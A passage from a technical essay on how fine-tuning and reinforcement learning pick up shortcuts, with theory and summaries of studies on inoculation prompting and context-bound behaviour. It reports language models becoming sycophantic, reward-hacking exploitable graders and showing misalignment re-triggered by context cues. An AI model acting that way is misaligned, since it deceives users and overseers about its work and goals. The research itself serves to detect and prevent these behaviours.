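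With geometric skew, longer training can make the classifier worse. If the faint cow on grass, (1, 2), and the clear cow on sand, (4, −2), from the earlier dataset are equally common, the first step is along (2.5, 0). The resulting classifier ignores the background and correctly classifies a faint cow on sand, but the max-margin classifier that training eventually approaches misclassifies it. Balancing the groups here keeps the early classifier from relying on the background but doesn't prevent the final one from doing so.

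Batch size may also affect which feature a network favors. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that gradient descent on the full dataset favors the shortcut, while small random batches favor the intended feature. In its experiments on colored MNIST digits, networks learned the color quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on color, and adding noise to the images increased it.

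Li and colleagues' theory makes the strong assumptions that separate subnetworks for the two features have already formed and that examples behave like players in a game, each switching to whichever feature lowers its loss more. Their result does not contradict the XOR theorem, which requires batches so large that their gradients are close to the average over the whole distribution. If they are right, two runs on the same data could rely on different features solely because their batch sizes differ.

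## What carries over to fine-tuning a pretrained model

Most of the theorems so far describe models that start with zero or small random weights and train for a very long time on inputs with one label each. Fine-tuning a language model breaks nearly all of these conditions. Part of the theory still applies, but to the features the pretrained model computes from its inputs rather than the raw inputs.

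### The assumptions one by one

On separable data, a linear classifier approaches a direction that does not depend on its starting weights, but fine-tuning is usually far too short for those weights to become irrelevant. Suppose that pretraining left a weight of 6 on shape and 0 on background, and that the only fine-tuning example is a blurred photograph with signed input (0, 1). Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the background weight at time t is log(1 + t). It equals the shape weight at about time 400, but reaches ten times that only at about time 10²⁶. In practice, the pretrained weights therefore still affect the final classifier under the logistic loss, as they do under the squared loss.

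Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data, so the results about early training, including those on copies and importance weights, are a better guide than the max-margin limit. Training on a small dataset for many epochs comes closer to the separable theory.

Developers usually fine-tune with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Each Adam step changes a weight by roughly the step size or less, so 1,000 steps of size 10⁻⁴ can move a weight by at most about 0.1. This bound keeps the fine-tuned model near the pretrained one, as measured by the largest change in any weight. But for the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the fitting solution nearest its start, so the bound does not identify which solution Adam reaches.

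Many runs also train only small added matrices. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer with weight matrix W computes (W + BA)h for input h, where W stays fixed and BA has a low rank r. Usually A starts random and B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. The effect of an example with input h on another with input h′ then depends on the dot product of Ah and Ah′ rather than that of h and h′. If h and h′ are perpendicular and have length 1, their dot product after a suitably scaled random projection has a standard deviation of 1/√r, or 0.25 for r = 16. Theorems that require nearly perpendicular examples may therefore not apply to LoRA, even if the pretrained features meet their conditions.

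The KKT theorem for networks requires a homogeneous network. Skip connections break homogeneity, and LoRA also breaks it because the fixed matrix W does not scale with A and B.

The targets also differ. A response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 200 training examples, each a context paired with its next token. The contexts overlap heavily, so these may count as far fewer than 200 distinct examples. If the intended rule determines only whether a response begins with a refusal, most of the later tokens provide little information about the rule but still contribute to the loss.

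### Contexts with several valid continuations

In ordinary classification, each input has one correct class, but in text, different tokens can follow the same context. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) works out what separability means for such data.

The analysis trains only the output layer. Each context's embedding h, the vector the network computes from that context, stays fixed. The output layer has a weight vector w_z for each token z and gives the token a score, or logit, of w_z·h. The model's probability for a token is proportional to exp(logit). A context's support is the set of tokens that follow it at least once in the training data.

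The best possible model gives every token exactly the frequency it has in the data. The loss at this point is the entropy of the data, which is above zero whenever some context has several continuations. Thrampoulidis shows that the loss can get arbitrarily close to this bound if and only if the data meet two conditions:

- Compatibility: some weights make the logit difference between any two tokens in a context's support equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.
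- Separability: some weights give all tokens in a context's support the same logit, at least 1 higher than the logit of every token outside it.

Compatibility and separability must both hold for all contexts at once. If every context has only one continuation, compatibility holds automatically and separability is the usual multiclass condition.

Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and the only context is "The cow stood on the", with the single number 1 as its embedding. In the data, "grass" follows three times, "sand" once and "moon" never. The logit of "grass" must exceed that of "sand" by log 3, or about 1.10, and the logit of "moon" must fall without limit relative to both. The weights for the three tokens approach

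(0.55, −0.55, 0) + r(1/3, 1/3, −2/3),

where r keeps growing. The model's probabilities tend to 75%, 25% and 0.

Thrampoulidis proves that gradient descent behaves this way whenever both conditions hold. The part of the weights that sets the odds among observed continuations converges to a finite solution. In the perpendicular directions, the weights grow without bound and turn toward a max-margin solution, where the margin is the gap between tokens inside and outside the support. This resembles Ji and Telgarsky's result for partly separable data.

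Copies therefore have a permanent effect here. Two more copies of the sentence that ends in "sand" would bring the limiting probabilities of "grass" and "sand" to 50% each. They would not change the max-margin part, which depends on which tokens follow each context but not on how often.

The embeddings can make compatibility fail. If a second context has the embedding 2, every logit difference doubles, so "grass" must be 9 times as frequent as "sand" in that context. Any other ratio keeps the loss above its bound. If the embeddings of all contexts are linearly independent, the output layer can set the logits for each context separately, and both conditions hold. But 1,000 responses of 200 tokens can contain 200,000 distinct contexts, and an embedding typically has only thousands of coordinates, so the embeddings can't all be linearly independent. Both conditions can then hold only if the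 continuations follow patterns that the embeddings express.

Thrampoulidis considers it essentially improbable that every context in practical language modeling has only one continuation. In fine-tuning data, though, a context includes the whole prompt, so exact repeats may be rare unless the dataset has several responses to the same prompt. Near-repeats are then more common. Suppose two equally frequent contexts have embeddings (1, ε/2) and (1, −ε/2) and are followed by different tokens. The data are separable for any positive ε, but the time gradient flow needs to reach a given confidence grows like 1/ε², so it takes 100 times as long with ε = 0.01 as with ε = 0.1. A short run would leave both tokens with a probability of about one half in both contexts, as if the contexts were the same.

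The theorem covers gradient descent on the output layer alone. Training the rest of the network changes the embeddings, and with them the conditions.

### A linear model on pretrained features

Close to the pretrained weights, a network behaves approximately like a linear model. Let θ₀ be the pretrained parameters and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For small Δ,

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ·φ(x), where φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀).

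Each coordinate of φ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with one parameter. In this approximation, φ(x) takes the place of the input x in linear regression. With the squared loss, gradient descent reaches the shortest Δ for which Δ·φ(x) equals the pretrained model's error, y − f(x; θ₀), on every training example. The output on a new input x′ then changes by a weighted sum of the dot products φ(xᵢ)·φ(x′), which are values of the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights.

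Different pretrained models can therefore learn different rules from the same training data. The cow on grass had the raw input (1, 2), where the first number is shape and the second is background, and a linear model trained on raw inputs misclassified the cow on sand, (1, −2). Suppose a pretrained model multiplies shape by 3 and background by 0.5, and we train only a linear output layer, starting from zero. The cow on grass then has features (3, 1), and the learned weights point in that direction. The cow on sand has features (3, −1), so its output is proportional to 9 − 1 = 8, and the model classifies it correctly.

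If only the output layer trains, φ(x) is the vector of last-layer features and the linear description is exact. If other layers train too, the description is an approximation, which fails once the parameters have moved far enough to change φ. This can happen quickly, as in a model that computes uvx from a single input x, with pretrained weights u = v = 1. To raise the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.2, the linear approximation changes both weights to 1.1, and the model then outputs 1.21. To raise the output to 5, it changes both weights to 3, and the model outputs 9. The equal weights that do give 5 are u = v = √5, where the tangent kernel is five times as large as at the start.

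With the logistic loss and separable data, the linear approximation breaks down if training continues long enough, because driving the loss toward zero requires Δ to grow without limit, which takes the parameters out of the region where the approximation holds. The max-margin classifier in the gradient features can therefore describe a stage of fine-tuning, but usually not its limit. With the squared loss, the linearized model has constant curvature, so the approximation has also failed in any run where the curvature rises substantially to the edge of stability. If the pretrained gradients barely represent the intended rule, as in the XOR task with small random weights, the network can learn the rule efficiently only if its features change.

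A developer can check the approximation by fine-tuning briefly and comparing the actual changes in output on held-out prompts with the changes the dot products predict. Even if the two match early in a run, they may differ later.

### A shortcut in pretrained video models

*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) tracked a shortcut during the fine-tuning of large pretrained models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about short videos of everyday actions. The intended feature was the content of the video, and the shortcut was any pattern in the wording of the question and options that correlated with the correct answer. To remove questions that were easy to guess, the researchers asked the base model each question three times without the video and dropped those it answered correctly every time.

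Fine-tuning built the shortcut anyway. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Test set | Model | With the video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | Base | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same source as training | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| New videos and questions | Base | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| New videos and questions | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% |

Fine-tuning did not raise accuracy on the new videos and questions, although the model could answer more questions without the video. The shortcut appeared in the first epoch, so early stopping would not have prevented it. It appeared with as few as 1,000 training questions and in all seven models that Shin and colleagues tested. The filter's failure also shows that a base model's answers are a poor guide to what it will learn, because its internal features may make a textual pattern easy to learn even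 if the model does not use that pattern before training.

Shin and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on those internal features. They run text-only questions through the base model and find the main directions of each layer's input activations, keeping enough to account for 95% of their squared length. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each LoRA update that would respond to these directions. In a linear layer, the tangent kernel between two examples contains the dot product of their input activations, so removing that part blocks most of the ways that training on one text-only input could affect the model's output on another.

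This method kept nearly all of the gain on the original kind of question and removed much of the rise in text-only accuracy. On six benchmarks from other sources, it improved on the base model by more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The result supports measuring the geometry in the pretrained model's features, but it does not test the full linear approximation, since activations in later layers still change when earlier layers change. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the projection also blocks valid new uses of the text.

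### Extractability and evidence

Controlled tests can show more precisely when a model adopts the intended rule, because the experimenter chooses both that rule and the shortcut. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) introduced such a test. It relates the rule a fine-tuned model adopts to how easily each feature can be extracted and to the share of training examples that provide evidence against the shortcut. In those examples, the shortcut feature appears without the intended one, so the two rules give different answers.

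Fine-tuned models tend to rely on the more extractable feature even if it predicts the label less well, according to the summary of the result in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023). More evidence against the shortcut moves the models toward the intended feature.

Both studies measure extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for a set of inputs using a classifier trained on the model's representation. If half of 1,000 inputs have the feature, transmitting the values takes about 1,000 bits without a classifier, but far fewer with one that becomes accurate after a few examples. A short description therefore means the feature is easy to extract.

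Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards for its own outputs instead of fixed targets. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating. The intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. A separate model scored the text's sentiment, and the reward was higher for positive text when the intended feature was present and for negative text when it was absent.

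The training prompts contained both features, neither, or only the shortcut, but never only the intended feature. When training included no shortcut-only prompts, models got more reward on test prompts that separated the two features if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In the task where it was easiest to extract, models handled shortcut-only prompts correctly without training on any. In three harder tasks, shortcut-only prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, in order of increasing difficulty, before models handled them correctly.

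The theory gives the same trade-off between the strength of a feature and the number of examples that contradict it. In Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a stronger shortcut keeps its early lead against a larger minority of contradicting examples. But Cruz and colleagues do not convert description lengths into the feature strengths that condition uses, so their results support the condition's direction but not its exact form.

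The results were also less clear for prompts that had only the intended feature. More evidence raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but not reliably in most of the others. A model can learn that the shortcut alone calls for negative text without learning what calls for positive text. In the hardest task, training on a large share of shortcut-only prompts led the model to write negative text regardless of the prompt. When half the training prompts have only the shortcut, three quarters of all prompts call for negative text, so the model can earn a good reward this way without using the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one shortcut at a time.

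Preferences between features can also depend on earlier fine-tuning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with the same 16 examples, which two rules fitted equally well. On pairs of sentences, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning. Adding examples that supported only the less standard rule raised the second version's agreement with that rule from 30.5% to 51.6% on average, or about even between the two rules. The experiment tested prompting, not fine-tuning, but it suggests that developers should measure extractability in the exact model they will fine-tune, not in an earlier version.

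### Counterexamples and later shortcuts

Two image experiments from 2026 test how quickly further training can remove a shortcut or bring one back. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 photographs, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker on every car image. They measured shortcut sensitivity as the share of 9,000 non-car test images whose predicted class changed when the marker was added. It rose from 0.012 before the marked training to 0.335 after it.

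They then added a few images to a further round of training. About half were images of other classes that carried the marker but kept their correct labels, and the rest were cars without the marker. A control run used the same images with no markers at all, and another used random images. The table shows how much each version lowered shortcut sensitivity:

| Images added | With marked counterexamples | Same images, no markers | Random images |
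|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 added images, about 25 of them marked, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Each of the five training epochs also used 5,000 ordinary images, which probably explains most of the reduction in the control runs. The marked images reduced sensitivity by 0.146 more than the same images without markers, and the reduction was larger in all five independently trained networks.

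The control makes this good evidence that examples in new positions help. The network saw the same objects with the same labels in both versions, but only the marked images contradicted the rule that the marker means a car. The effect also leveled off, as twenty times as many images only doubled the reduction in sensitivity, and some sensitivity remained. Zhang and colleagues stress that they knew the shortcut in advance, which developers often do not.

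Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied the opposite change. They overlaid a texture on each CIFAR10 image and varied how often it matched the class. They then tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object. Networks trained with textures that matched 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes, classified 30.5% of these images by the object. Networks trained with textures that matched 75% of the time classified only 8.8% by the object.

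One epoch of fine-tuning on data that favored the shortcut nearly erased this advantage. Accuracy on the conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and the networks predicted the texture's class in 82.7% of cases. After 48 epochs, they did so every time.

These were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and they recognized the objects poorly to begin with. Park and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers on the fixed features of six image networks, most of them large and pretrained, and on raw pixels. This is the case in which a linear description is exact. The average results on conflicting images were as follows:

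| Share of training images with matching texture | Classified by object | Classified by texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The steepest fall came between 75% and 100%, when the last exceptions disappeared from the training data. The classifiers could fit those exceptions only by using the object or incidental details. Once they were gone, the object and the texture each fitted every example, and the texture was apparently easier to extract. Pretraining had given these networks useful object features, but the new output layer still did not use them.

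### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next responses, so there is no fixed dataset whose margin or convex hull could determine the final model.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how unrewarded behavior can spread in this process. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a hint from the user, and 0 otherwise. Let ω be the probability of the response after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old model is 1, so the change in the trait's frequency is

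E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of ω and s. This is a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If the score s can itself change during training, as it can for a trait measured inside the network, the equation has a second term for that change.

Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are correct and agree with the hint, 20% are correct and disagree, 10% are wrong and agree, and 30% are wrong and disagree. An update multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.85. Correct responses rise from 60% to 66%. Agreement also rises, from 50% to 52.5%, although the reward depends only on correctness, because correct responses agree with the hint more often than wrong ones do.

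Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters as it was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether its answers followed the suggestion. The running total of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

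This confirms that the estimates are accurate, but it does not amount to a forecast. Computing ω requires the model after the update, so the equation describes how a trait spread without saying in advance which updates the data will cause. In the linear approximation, the geometry supplies this missing step. If φ is now the gradient of a response's log-probability, an update with step size η changes the log-probability of a response with gradient φ′ by about

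η Σᵢ Aᵢ φᵢ·φ′,

where the sum runs over the responses in the training batch and Aᵢ is positive for those with an above-average reward. A response that the model has not yet written can thus become more likely if its gradient points in a similar direction to those of rewarded responses.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report that they verified it across several reinforcement learning setups. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can change those pressures instead of only correcting the resulting behavior.

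The starting model has a large influence because it writes the first training data. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this influence, including what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A simple calculation shows how such dynamics can arise. Suppose a model has one adjustable logit for each of three kinds of response to a single prompt: correct by the intended rule, correct by a shortcut, and wrong. Both kinds of correct response earn a reward of 1, and wrong ones earn 0. The expected gradient for each logit is the response's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Following this gradient until 99% of responses are correct gives:

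| Response | Probability at the start | Probability when 99% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the intended rule | 10% | 98.6% |
| Correct by the shortcut | 1% | 0.4% |
| Wrong | 89% | 1% |

The intended rule dominates only because the model used it more often at the start. If the starting probabilities of the two rules were reversed, 98.6% of the responses would come from the shortcut.

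## How contrasting examples change what fine-tuning teaches

Suppose every training example that shows some behavior also contains the same two cues, a task and a fixed context such as a name in the prompt. A model can fit these examples by linking the behavior to the task, to the context, or partly to each. Since all of these fit the data, the implicit bias of training determines which one the model learns. Adding examples that have only one of the cues and lack the behavior can make the model link the behavior to the other cue instead.

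In an invented regression, let the task cue have size 3 and the context cue size 1. The first training example contains both, so its input is (3, 1), and its target is 1. The minimum-norm solution is a multiple of this input:

| Training examples | Weights | Output for the task cue alone | Output for the context cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, target 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 copies of the same | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
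| Both cues, target 1; task cue alone, target 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both cues, target 1; context cue alone, target 0 | (0.33, 0) | 1 | 0 |

When a model trains only on the first example, which has both cues, the larger task cue supplies nine tenths of the output. Suppose a second example has only the task cue and a target of 0. Training on it alone teaches the model nothing, because zero weights already fit it. Training on both examples forces the task weight to zero, so the context cue has to supply the first example's whole target. A contrasting example with the opposite label changes a max-margin classifier in a similar way, because it becomes a second support vector.

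### Number lists and answers in German

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found this pattern in language models. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists, which contain no German words. Such data can still pass on a trait when the model that wrote it and the model trained on it start from the same weights, an effect known as subliminal learning. The contrasting examples were lists that the model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or none.

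| Fine-tuning data | German answers to ordinary questions that mention Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Michael lists | 0% |
| The same lists, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 Michael lists | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 Michael lists and 100,000 contrasting lists | 72.0% |

The model trained on the mixture never answered in German when the question contained another name or no name. Removing the names from all the training examples brought the rate of German answers to 0% in all nine versions of the experiment, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The control with equal training steps matters most because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the larger dataset trained the model for longer.

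Clarke and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's hidden state (the vector of its internal activations) toward German. Instructing the original model to answer in German shifts it by 736 units. Training on 100,000 Michael lists alone shifted it by 100 units for questions that mentioned Michael and 51 for other names, although the model answered none of them in German. Training on the mixture shifted it by 600 units for Michael and about 30 for other names. Training on the Michael lists alone had apparently taught the model a weak, general version of the trait. This comparison covers only one model of each kind.

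### A regression with a penalty

To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues use a regression like the one above, with a penalty on large weights. Let θ be the full strength of the trait, and let b_task and b_name be the amounts that the two cues contribute to the output on a Michael list. With n_p Michael lists and n_c contrasting examples, the fit minimizes

n_p(θ − b_task − b_name)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_name².

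The constants a and c come from the penalty. The task cue is assumed to be much larger than the name, so it can contribute the same amount with a smaller weight, and a is much smaller than c. The number q is 1 if the contrasting examples have exactly the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. Since those examples have target 0 and no name, they act purely as an extra penalty on b_task. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait that the name produces:

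L = b_name/θ = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues plot this for a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 Michael lists, L is 3% without contrasting examples, 63% with 5,000 contrasting examples and 76% with 100,000. Adding Michael lists cannot make up for a lack of contrasting examples, because without them L stays below a/(a + c), about 3%. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the formula gives the same values as the invented regression, 0.1 and 1.

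The formula also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, L is highest when the data mixes Michael lists with contrasting lists. With 30,000 examples in total, the rate of German answers was 0% when all or none of the examples were Michael lists, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were. Replacing the contrasting lists with general instruction data, for which q should be close to zero, reduced the rate to 0%.

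Some results do not fit the explanation. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 or more Michael lists without any contrast, which the formula rules out. Gemma also answered in German 88% to 98% of the time after training with AdamW on a mixture, but never after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. This is hard to explain with a penalty on squared weights, which is closer to the implicit bias of plain gradient descent. In the invented regression, sign descent would move both weights equally, to (0.25, 0.25), so the context cue alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.1. The runs without AdamW may also have trained too little, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge.

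### What counts as a contrast

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In a second experiment's training examples, users named Michael asked for a kind of bird and got one of 208 names that have been out of use since the nineteenth century. After fine-tuning on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions that mentioned Michael in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice got current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. A language model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found this judge lenient. The added examples worked best when the current names belonged to the same species as the old ones. Names of other species worked less well, and general instruction data did not work at all.

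A small image classifier behaved similarly. Its training data included 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, all labeled 7 and marked with a white patch in one corner, along with correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network could fit these by linking the label 7 to the patch or to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. It labeled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of steps, so the increase came from adding images with the same shapes as the patched ones.

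Psychologists know a similar effect from animal learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, when two cues appear together before a reward, a strong association with one limits what the animal learns about the other. Presenting the stronger cue without the reward weakens its association and lets the animal learn more about the other. The model's update rule is exactly the one gradient descent uses for linear regression with squared error.

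### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use the same division between cues on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model during training to produce an unwanted behavior that appears in the data, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. A model trained with an instruction to capitalize later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

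Two mechanisms could produce this. First, the instruction is a context cue that always accompanies the behavior, so it supplies part of the output that the task would otherwise supply. Second, the instruction already makes the original model produce the behavior, which leaves less error for training to correct. In the invented regression, if the context cue starts with a weight of 0.8, the remaining error is 0.2, and gradient descent moves the weights only from (0, 0.8) to (0.06, 0.82). The task cue alone then gives an output of 0.18, compared with 0.9 when the context cue's weight starts at zero.

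Tan and colleagues favor the second mechanism, and several results support it. In their tests, instructions that did not describe the unwanted behavior had little effect on emergent misalignment. After they taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction, though a similar test with capital letters gave a weaker result. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly each instruction elicited the behavior before training and how well it prevented the behavior afterward. The correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions at all, so the comparison failed.

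But the first mechanism contributes too. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that in some setups but not others, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed a trait when they were present in training and absent in testing. Rewording an inoculation prompt thousands of ways weakened its link to the behavior. This often restored desired traits that a fixed prompt had suppressed, but usually brought back some of the unwanted ones. Each data point came from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a larger comparison, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts did.

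Inoculation can also remove a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. They then tested it on data with the opposite pattern. Stating the pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. However, the developer must know the shortcut in advance, and small changes in wording can greatly change how well inoculation works. In another task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behavior.

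Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

### Behavior that stays tied to its context

If training links a behavior to a context, the behavior can return when the context does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Harmful fish recipes made up 20% of the set, and the rest were normal recipes without fish, which provided the contrast. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

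Inoculated models can fail in the same way, even under prompts that only resemble the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of these models took on the unwanted persona from the training data even when prompted never to adopt unexpected characters. The two instructions have opposite meanings but share many words, and a model may represent them similarly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that prompts bring back a suppressed behavior more strongly when their hidden states are closer to those of the inoculation context, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than comparing the text alone.

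Training a model on its own responses makes the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misaligned answers later. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked other questions with the exact inoculation prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training responses, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the responses, similar and opposite prompts had no measurable effect. Using self-written responses was much less helpful for one of the other two models tested.

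Contrasting examples can strengthen the link between an inoculation prompt and misaligned behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored, under a prompt that asked for it. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the training data also included ordinary examples under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% with the inoculation prompt and was 4.5% with the normal one. These figures come from the point in each run where the rate was highest, so they overstate the typical effect. Still, a developer who tested the inoculated examples separately would have seen little of this misalignment.

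The same kind of contrast can help keep a behavior out of ordinary use. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which 95% of the examples showed both a desired and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the desired one. They gave the inoculation prompt to the examples with both traits and varied ordinary prompts to the rest, which they repeated until they made up a quarter of training. Across six combinations of models and traits, the models showed less of the unwanted trait and more of the desired one under ordinary prompts than when every example was inoculated. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct examples. The copies therefore helped, as the theory of short training runs predicts, although they would not change a max-margin limit.

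Another approach is to show the context without the behavior. *ContextLift* (2026) copies generic training questions and begins each copy with a sentence from the risky context, such as a remark about security alerts.

### How far a behavior spreads

Whether a learned behavior stays in its training context also depends on how different the model's internal state is in that context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on four behaviors (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking), each under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each model they measured narrowness, the rate of the behavior under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts.

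Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also averaged each model's hidden states over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, then measured the cosine distance from the average without a system prompt. Prompts at a greater distance led to narrower behavior, with a correlation, averaged over the four behaviors, of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They interpret this as evidence that all contexts share a default persona, and that training close to it therefore changes the model everywhere. The linear model on pretrained features predicts much the same result from its dot products, without assuming a persona.

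A correlation could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. They trained Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without a system prompt, which cut the distance from 0.022 to 0.001. Behaviors later fine-tuned under that prompt spread further. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Similar training on two unrelated prompts barely changed the distance and had no consistent effect on narrowness. They caution that distance predicts which of several contexts will give narrower behavior, not how far a given behavior will spread, and they tested only fixed system prompts.

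Contrasting examples can override the effect of distance, even when they cover only one prompt. Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt close to the default, and in 39.4% of answers under many other prompts. Adding the original model's responses without a system prompt to the training data raised the first rate to 62.7% and cut the second to 4.0%.

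In reinforcement learning on coding problems with an exploitable grader, a related penalty on changes in the model's responses without a system prompt also cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Inoculation prompting left hacking at 23–45%. Here the penalty suppressed hacking even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model try the exploit too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

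### Why examples cannot be judged singly

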